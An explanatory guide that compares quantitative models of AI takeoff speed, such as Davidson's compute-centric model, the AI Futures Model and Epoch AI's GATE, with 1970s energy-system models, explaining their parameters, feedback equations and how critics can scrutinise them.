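# How to Scrutinize and Contest Quantitative Models of AI Takeoff: Lessons from Energy Modelling

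## Takeoff models, energy models and why they are compared

A takeoff model is a set of equations that estimates how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) improves once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists attempts to model this with differential equations going back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, though the models that policymakers now read date from the 2020s. An energy-system model computes which mix of fuels, power plants and refineries could meet a country's needs decades ahead. Governments came to rely on such models after the oil shock of 1973, and experts have publicly disputed them ever since. The two are worth comparing because both turn guesses about the future into precise-looking numbers that officials have to act on before anyone can check them.

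### What a quantitative model contains

A quantitative model has inputs, equations and outputs. A short calculation in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) shows all three. It estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily take over 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could take over all of them. Davidson guesses that training the second kind of AI needs about 10,000 times as much computing as training the first, counting better software as extra computing. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson also estimates that human investment alone closes about half an order of magnitude per year. Dividing four by one half gives an output of eight years.

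The four and the one half are parameters, meaning numbers the modeller supplies, such as a doubling time or a cost. Davidson considers any gap between one and eight orders of magnitude plausible. At the same speed, the smallest of those gaps takes two years to cross and the largest takes sixteen.

A structural assumption is a choice about which quantities a model contains and which equations link them. The division above leaves out the possibility that AI that can do some of the tasks will speed up research on its successor. Davidson's full model, which also treats human investment in more detail, gives about 12 years without this effect and about 5 years with it. A reader could vary the two original parameters without discovering that the effect was missing, so structural assumptions are usually harder to spot than doubtful numbers.

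A scenario is a run of the model under one stated set of inputs. It shows how long takeoff would last if the gap were a certain width and investment grew at a certain rate, and nobody has to believe those inputs are right. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with probabilities, and somebody has to endorse it. To produce a forecast, Davidson ran the full model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then adjusted the results by eye for things the model omits. The final estimate had a median of 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute with an economic model of AI on its website, warns users against this, explaining that the model's outputs depend on the chosen equations and parameters and are not Epoch AI's own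 predictions.

### What takeoff models estimate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The term also refers to the speed of that change. Forecasters treat when takeoff starts as a separate question, which they call "timelines". Policymakers care about the length of takeoff because it is the time they have to notice what is happening and respond, and a one-year takeoff fits inside a single budget cycle.

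Researchers define the start and end of takeoff differently, and Davidson admits to not knowing a very principled way to choose them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence and used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its takeoff runs from the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate for this period is 1.5 years at full speed. Davidson's median of 3 years covers a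 different period, so the two numbers do not mean that one forecaster expects progress twice as fast as the other.

Most of the models fall into two families. Compute-centric models treat computing power as the main driver of AI progress. Their central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Software that trains an equally able AI on half the chips counts the same as doubling the chips. The modeller estimates how much effective compute each level of ability requires, projects how fast chips, spending and better software will supply it, and speeds up the projection as AI takes over research work. The output is a date or a duration. Early versions, by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, based the requirement on the number of operations the human brain performs per second. Newer ones, such as the AI Futures Project's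 *AI Futures Model* (2025), extrapolate from how AI systems perform on measured tasks.

Economic models start from the production of goods and services. Workers and machines perform tasks, and output rises as AI takes over a growing share of them. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which let AI take over still more tasks. The models produce paths for growth, investment and consumption. These paths depend heavily on how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow down everything else, and on how much it costs to build data centres and factories quickly. *GATE* (2025), the model on Epoch AI's website, is an economic model. Epoch AI presents it as an integrated assessment model, meaning one that joins several fields in one system of equations. Climate researchers use the same term for models that combine the climate with the economy. The families overlap considerably, since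 *GATE* has a compute-centric part and Davidson borrows equations from growth economics.

### What an energy-system model computes

Energy models of the 1960s mostly covered one fuel or one industry, such as an oil company's refineries. Models of whole energy systems followed in the early 1970s, and *Energy models for planning and policy assessment* (Rath-Nagel and Voss, 1981) describes how they work. The modeller draws a network that runs from coal, oil, gas, uranium and sunlight, through power plants and refineries, to uses such as heating, steelmaking and driving. The modeller then enters the demand for these uses in each future period, the cost and efficiency of every technology, and limits on what people can build or extract, and perhaps on pollution. A computer finds the supply mix, often for decades ahead, that meets demand at the lowest total cost within these limits. One such model,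 MARKAL, which laboratories in the United States and West Germany developed together for 15 member countries of the International Energy Agency, included about 200 technologies.

This procedure finds the cheapest mix under the stated conditions, which may not be the mix people build. The basic version also makes a conspicuous structural assumption that consumers use the same amount of energy however expensive it becomes, because demand is an input. Later models linked energy to the rest of the economy partly to remove this assumption. Rath-Nagel and Voss thought that forecasting could not be a sensible aim for such models. They wanted planners to use them to find next steps that nobody would regret under many different futures.

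### Why governments came to depend on them

William Hogan gives an insider's account in *Energy Modeling for Policy Studies* (2002). He joined a tiny analysis office in the US Department of the Interior in September 1973, a month before the Arab oil embargo. Oil prices jumped, and the White House, Congress and the press all wanted to know how large the shortage would be. Newspapers were printing conflicting estimates, and Hogan traced them all to the same government oil expert, who had never written down the reasoning. The office's first energy model was a set of tables whose rows and columns had to add up.

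In November 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American reliance on foreign energy by 1980. The oil industry had its own studies but, given the mood of the time, the government could not rely on them. Earlier government reports summarized what their writers believed and gave officials no way to test what a different policy would do. So hundreds of analysts collected supply and demand figures for each fuel and region, and a large model combined them. Officials could then change an assumption and see the result within hours.

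Some results were useful because nobody had expected them. When the analysts tightened the model's emission standards for new power plants to cut coal use, coal use rose. The standards made new plants more expensive, so it was cheaper to keep old, inefficient ones running for longer. Hogan regards that insight, more than the numbers, as the main product. The project's 1974 report also concluded that energy independence could not be achieved by 1980, contrary to what the president had promised.

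Other countries built models too. Reviews by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, had catalogued about 144 of them by 1976. Officials did not always follow the results. A 1975 analysis found no economic case for subsidizing synthetic fuels, but the United States later set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation, "at great cost and no benefit" in Hogan's judgement.

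### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, the data are often too limited to choose between two reasonable equations, and the choice can determine the result. Early models of the oil cartel OPEC suggested that it was already charging about as much as it profitably could, roughly $11 a barrel in 1973 dollars. In 1975, US government analysts found that this result depended on assuming that the demand curve for oil was a straight line. If each 1% rise in price instead cuts demand by the same percentage, a seemingly innocuous change, the cartel's most profitable price is far higher. The analysts had no good evidence on the shape of the curve. Hogan reports that the government classified the finding to avoid helping OPEC and quietly used higher oil prices in its next round of scenarios.

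Something very similar happened fifty years later. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research. If it can, a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. They used data from four companies over eleven years. One version of their equation indicated that labour and computing power are substitutes, but a version that accounts for the growing scale of leading models indicated that each needs the other.

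When modellers lack data for a parameter, they choose a value by judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can change on its website. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) finds that IIASA's 1981 global energy study also relied on experts' guesses. This is hard to avoid, but a guess in a table of inputs looks just like a measurement.

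Both kinds of model also make long-range projections. IIASA's scenarios ran to 2030. AI horizons can be shorter, but they count as long here because the uncertainty is so wide. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% chance that coding would be fully automated between mid-2027 and 2085, with 10% on either side. The stakes are also high in both cases. A country lives with its power plants for decades. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under researchers' direction, calls for the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models and macroeconomic projections get.

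Finally, many of the modellers have known views on policy. Wolfgang Häfele, who led the IIASA study, envisaged large, centralized energy supply. The energy analyst Amory Lovins, who wanted small-scale renewables and efficiency, accused Häfele's group of underestimating the costs of technologies it liked and overestimating the costs of others. The AI Futures Project publishes policy plans alongside its forecasts. These views don't show that a model is wrong, and critics have preferences too. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, argued that IIASA's biases were as legitimate as anyone else's, but that strong claims to objectivity had hidden them.

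### Where the comparison fails

Energy has physical units. The energy that enters a power plant equals the electricity and waste heat that leave it, and engineers know roughly how efficient a plant can be. Someone who distrusts an energy scenario can start by checking that its energy inputs and outputs balance.

Part of a takeoff model can be treated the same way, since chips, calculations and electricity all have units, but AI capability has no agreed unit. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a 2026 update that this is a problem even for effective compute. Calling new software twice as efficient means that it reaches the same ability with half the training compute, so somebody has to decide what counts as the same ability. One candidate measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.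 But it is unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a related worry that, strictly speaking, models in which the growing quantity is efficiency describe a rapid increase in the amount of AI labour and leave out any increase in its intelligence. Physical limits can therefore constrain the computing side of a takeoff model, but the step from computing to research ability remains open to argument.

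The other big difference is in AI's favour, because its forecasts can be checked against events within months. Critics of the IIASA study could not wait until 2030 to see whether its projections held, so *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) tested the model's internal workings instead. The AI Futures Project has already graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, more than once, and in 2026 it estimated that actual progress was about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group released its timelines model.

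However, evidence of this sort covers only the approach to takeoff. A forecaster can be right about coding tools and revenue in 2026 and still have the wrong equations for what happens after AI takes over the research, which is where fast and slow forecasts differ most. Critics of takeoff models are in roughly the same position on that period as critics of energy models were, and have to examine the model itself.

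### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining the published result again from the same code and data, while replication means testing the result by rebuilding the analysis independently or with new data. In Davidson's short calculation, a reader who enters a gap of 4 and a speed of 0.5 in a spreadsheet and gets 8 years has reproduced the result, which rules out an arithmetic error but little else. Another reader might go back to the records of AI training runs and estimate the speed at one order of magnitude per year. This attempt at replication would change the answer to 4 years, even though the original 8 can still be reproduced.

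METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) comes close to a replication. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, built a separate model with 8 parameters rather than rerunning the AI Futures Model, which has 33. Such work is still rare. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated Davidson's model or Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential one before it. Wynne saw a similar gap in energy modelling. Members of an established science tend to know informally which results to discount, but the big policy models spanned several disciplines and had no such community.

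## How compute-centric models produce a date

A compute-centric model produces a date in four steps. The first projects how many chips investment will buy. The second multiplies this by gains in software efficiency to get effective compute. The third sets a threshold of effective compute above which AI can take over research tasks that people do today. In the fourth, that AI speeds up work on software, so effective compute grows faster and reaches the next threshold sooner. Researchers have measured the past growth of chips and, less reliably, of software efficiency. The last two steps depend heavily on judgement, and the fourth uses an equation whose most important parameter lies close to the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

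### From investment to effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects the available estimates for each input. The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. These figures are measurements, although developers have disclosed little about the models they trained after 2024.

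Modellers have to judge how long the growth in compute will last, because chip factories, power supplies or investors' money could run short. They then enter their projection into the model's equations. They also have to divide the compute between uses. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages to training, experiments and running automated coders.

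Software efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Matching the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates range from threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to tenfold for the whole training process.

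A figure that looks measured can contain a judgement. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson started with two estimates, that training efficiency doubles every 8 months and that the cost efficiency of running models doubles about every 4. They thought 8 months was too slow because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and 4 months too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They therefore used the midpoint, 6 months.

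If training compute grows fourfold in a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. Multiplying the two relies on the structural assumption that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that large runs benefit more, with pretraining progress of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

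This could matter a lot for takeoff, because if the best new algorithms only pay off on huge training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips will run out of useful software improvements, however many AI researchers it has. Cunningham and colleagues also give an explanation that is more reassuring for modellers who multiply. Companies were scaling up all along, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that pay off on smaller training runs. The historical data fit both explanations.

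### Setting the threshold

To turn a growth rate into a date, the modeller needs to know how much effective compute is enough. Suppose that automating an AI company's coding takes 1,000 times today's amount. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the company gets there in just under three years. If it takes 100,000 times today's amount, the company needs a little over four and a half years. A hundredfold disagreement about the threshold therefore moves the date by less than two years if growth stays this fast, but by much more if growth slows before the company gets there.

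Nobody can measure the threshold before an AI has crossed it, so modellers have estimated it from the human brain or from the trend in a benchmark. They also tend to make the threshold gradual, as Davidson did with the gap between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. In these models, AI starts to help with research long before it can do the whole job.

### The software feedback equation

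The help that AI gives to research enters the models through an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. If A is software efficiency and R is research input, then

growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

where a is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the research input gives twice the speed, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better.

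The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to software research. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. So if r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient.

While humans do the research, R depends on hiring and budgets. If R grows at a constant rate, A's growth settles at a steady rate, with r doublings of A for every doubling of R. Companies must keep increasing their research to sustain that rate.

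Once AI does all the research, R depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R in the equation, and absorbing any constant into a, gives

growth rate of A = a × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the extra AI researchers can offset, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

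With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.19 for r = 0.8, and its effect compounds. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take around three years with r = 1.2, five years with r = 1, and more than twelve years with r = 0.8. With r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, which is impossible, so models that allow r above 1 need some upper limit on how good software can get. A λ below 1 brings both factors closer to 1, which makes the acceleration or slowdown gentler but doesn't change which of the two occurs.

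### How well anyone knows r

In the long run, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, so r can be estimated by dividing the first growth rate by the second. Cunningham and colleagues use about threefold a year for both, which makes r about 1. *GATE* uses 1.25, which comes from work by Erdil and colleagues on software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It also allows for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in the parameter that corresponds to β. The evidence is therefore far too imprecise to establish whether r is above or below 1.

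More careful statistics won't easily fix this, because it is unclear what to count as research input. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, and a faster-growing input means a lower r. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should at least explain progress better than assuming that research input has no effect. They report that often no available measure does.

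The equation also does not yet match present conditions, because people still do much of the research and R does not rise in step with A. Better software raises research input only to the extent that more capable AI makes the whole research effort more productive. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this effect is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Assuming that r is 1 and that the historical relationship between compute and the index holds, they calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%.

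For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15%, even though they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. In this framework, full automation is not enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the value of r or a shortage of compute can still prevent one. I.J. Good, by contrast, argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

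### When experiments need more chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company has a million of them but no more chips for experiments than before, most will be waiting for results. Modellers usually represent this with a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, which combines research labour L and experiment compute K into one research input:

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

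Here α (alpha) is the weight on labour, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily extra labour can make up for missing compute. Below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning the scarcer one limits the total. Above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely replace the other. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α × K^(1−α).

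The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with equal weights, fixed compute and ρ = −0.2. The table extends this calculation to other values and shows the factor by which research input rises when only labour increases.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
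| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

For a tenfold increase in labour, the last three rows are fairly close, so a company that had only observed changes of that size would struggle to tell them apart. But takeoff models apply the formula to increases of a thousandfold and more, where the rows differ greatly. A ceiling also affects the feedback equation, because once R stops rising with the number of AI researchers, progress slows even if r is well above 1, unless the company gets more chips or learns to run better experiments.

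Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from company data, but got opposite answers depending on which equation they used, so its value is still a judgement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies publish almost nothing about how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems as researchers, and that amount can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

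### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then projected when a developer could afford it. Cotra converted expected software progress into an equivalent amount of extra training compute. The median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. The model did not include AI speeding up its own development.

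Davidson's full takeoff model of 2023 kept Cotra's approach to the compute requirement but added the feedback. In the model, AI gradually takes over the many tasks that make up software and hardware research. Davidson's original inputs gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's explanation of its current model, reports that compute and software then grew faster than Davidson had expected, and that entering the measured growth rates into the same equations moves the date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

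A later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, leaves out hardware and partial automation to look more carefully at software progress after full automation.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used a benchmark as its reference point instead of the brain. One version extended METR's time horizon trend along an upward-bending curve until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI that would make a company as productive as if it had 30 copies of every engineer, each as good as its best engineer and working 30 times as fast. The model's median dates fell in 2027 and 2028. For the takeoff that followed, the modellers guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened those times according to how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

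The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was about three to five years later than the old model's, depending on which version of the old model is used. The difference came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. The most important change was to how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

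### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same equations throughout, but its modellers divide the result into three stages because different parts of the equations dominate at different times.

Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder. For the calculation, the modellers define it as an AI that could replace all the human coders in a present-day project that had no other AI, without slowing the project down or using more than 5% of its compute. In the December version, they used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this takes. METR plots time horizon against each AI system's release date. The modellers estimated the effective compute available on each date, replotted the trend against effective compute and extended it to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

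METR measured the trend, but the modellers had to judge which time horizon to treat as its end point. Lifland estimated around 130 years of human work. Daniel Kokotajlo said he was unsure whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The modellers also had to choose the shape of the curve. They prefer one that grows faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

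Between today and that point, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105% by default, so that it crosses 100% at a finite amount of effective compute. METR's Thomas Kwa called the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The model combines the coding tasks using a CES function with an elasticity of about one third, so the tasks that AI can't yet do considerably limit the gains from those it can. The model also discounts extra coders who work in parallel, so having 100 times as many coders helps roughly as much as having the same number work 10 times as fast.

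A second CES function combines coding labour with experiment compute to determine how many experiments the project runs. Its median ρ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. METR's eight-parameter model uses Cobb-Douglas for this step. The AI Futures Project avoided Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress, which Lifland found implausible.

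Stage 2 runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all the research without human help and judges what to try as well as the best human researcher. By this time coding takes little effort and experiments limit the pace of research, so the important skill is research taste, the modellers' term for the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from them. Research input becomes the number of experiments multiplied by taste.

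In the December version, the best human researcher in a thousand got about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The evidence on how taste varies between people includes a survey with 12 respondents. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. The rate of improvement is estimated from how fast AI has moved through the human range on various past measures. Kwa pointed out that the formula also has to work far outside the human range. It implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, which can't be checked because no such person exists.

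Stage 3 begins once AI does all the research, and ends near the limits of how intelligent AI can be. It includes two widely used milestones. One is AI that matches or beats leading experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The other is superintelligence, which the modellers place twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. The modellers say they calculate these general abilities only very roughly from the model's measure of research ability.

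The speed of Stage 3 depends largely on a version of the r test. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste, better taste alone makes progress accelerate. With the December median inputs, the number is smaller than β. The modellers calculated that each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take about 1.2 times as long as the last, from 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). This is the formula from the example above with r at about 0.79. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. The model also adds new chips during takeoff, so many runs without this acceleration still reach superintelligence within a few years.

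The modellers' own forecasts differ from the model's output. Lifland moved the December median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Lifland also forecast a faster takeoff than the simulations showed, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

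### The August 2026 change

The horizon that an Automated Coder needs was the least certain input to Stage 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to find this threshold. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they track uplift minus 1. A simplified version assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals.

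Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

There is evidence behind each of the three numbers, but none is a straightforward measurement:

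- **Uplift today.** A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own staff survey gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2. With the same doubling time, 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029 and 4 to about September 2027.
- **Doubling time.** Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The later survey covered an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.
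- **Uplift at the Automated Coder.** The full model gives 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans do.

Uplift can also be estimated from how much code engineers produce. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For a researcher who spends half the time coding, the Cobb-Douglas function converts this into a research output increase of the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that other elasticities give nearly the same answer because two effects cancel. But this estimate treats every extra line as equally valuable, and much AI-written code may be worth less than what engineers wrote before.

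In the full model, today's uplift and its doubling time determine the curve of coding automation, which in turn determines the threshold. Uplift also no longer grows as a simple exponential, because its growth responds to changes in compute and to AI's own contribution to research, and speeds up as the Automated Coder gets closer.

The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project extends this trend to the revenue a company with an Automated Coder might have. Companies report revenue, so the trend is better measured than uplift, but the revenue level at which coding is fully automated is a guess. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the modellers also judged that growth would soon slow and used five- to sevenfold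 a year.

The update also changed how the model simulates takeoff. The December version applied each software improvement immediately, but a real company has to train a new model to benefit from many of them. The new version simulates those training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The dates assume that development is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

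The methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share the rest of the model, including its compute projections. The modellers acknowledged that they could have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing uplift inputs for the full model.

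The forecasters' own final estimates differed more than those from the three methods. The median date for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

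## How economic models reach opposite growth forecasts

A compute-centric model can forecast when AI research will be fully automated without estimating how much richer people would become. Economic models do estimate this, but their results differ greatly. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. In *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, the world economy grows by very roughly 6 to 60% a year while AI takes over people's work.

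The two sides disagree less about economic theory than a reader might infer from these numbers. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over, how quickly, and what happens to the remaining tasks.

### How GATE works

The compute module of *GATE* turns money into effective compute. Investors can spend on chips, on research into better chips, or on research into better software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design only helps once somebody buys the new chips. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of investment, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. Both kinds of research follow Charles Jones's equation, with money as the research input, and progress slows as efficiency nears a ceiling. *GATE* also caps the world's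 usable compute at what 1% of Earth's solar energy could power.

The automation module turns effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do. The user supplies the compute needed to automate every task and a gap, borrowed from Davidson, between that level and the level at which automation starts to spread. Within the gap, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks at the start and the gap is four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase then automates another 22.5% of tasks, so all tasks are automated after the fourth.

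The compute that matters here is mostly that of the largest training run, but a developer can partly make up for a smaller run by letting the AI run longer on each task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much compute per task has the same effect as making the training run 10 times larger. Training uses some of the compute, and the rest runs "digital workers". The modellers count these workers by dividing the compute available for a task by the compute needed to match one human worker's output.

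The production module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, and optionally with something in fixed supply, such as land. On tasks that AI can do, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a human. The tasks are complements in a CES function, so the ones AI can't do yet limit total output. The module holds technology outside AI constant, which by itself lowers growth.

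In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to maximize the population's consumption over all future years, with later years counting for less. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation will take and the eventual reward is enormous, so the planner invests heavily long before AI earns anything. By default, workers who lose a task to AI immediately move to tasks that AI can't do.

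### GATE's results, with and without frictions

In *GATE*, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Even with modest returns to research, the modelled economy gets enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Growth rises to 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and most of the gains come over about a decade.

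Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a follow-up that used the default settings, found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI to automate about 50 to 70% of tasks, which is still short of full automation. The modellers had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how soon it came.

One reason for caution is that, with the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. The modellers call this unrealistic. The result arises because the planner has foresight and control over the world's savings that no actual investor has.

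Two optional additions to *GATE* make the planner more like a real investor. The first reflects that a company has less reason to pay for research when it also benefits competitors. The user chooses a number that divides the apparent value of research spending, and the planner then spends less on research. The second makes the planner uncertain which of several curves relates compute to automation. Some of the curves level off before AI can do everything, and the planner can't tell them apart until compute reaches the point where they separate. This tends to reduce or delay investment. Users can also prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks, although *GATE* reports that this usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth.

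Under the uncertainty option, the planner may doubt that full automation is possible, but the true curve always reaches it. A user can therefore find out how much investors' doubts would slow growth, but not what would happen if full automation were impossible.

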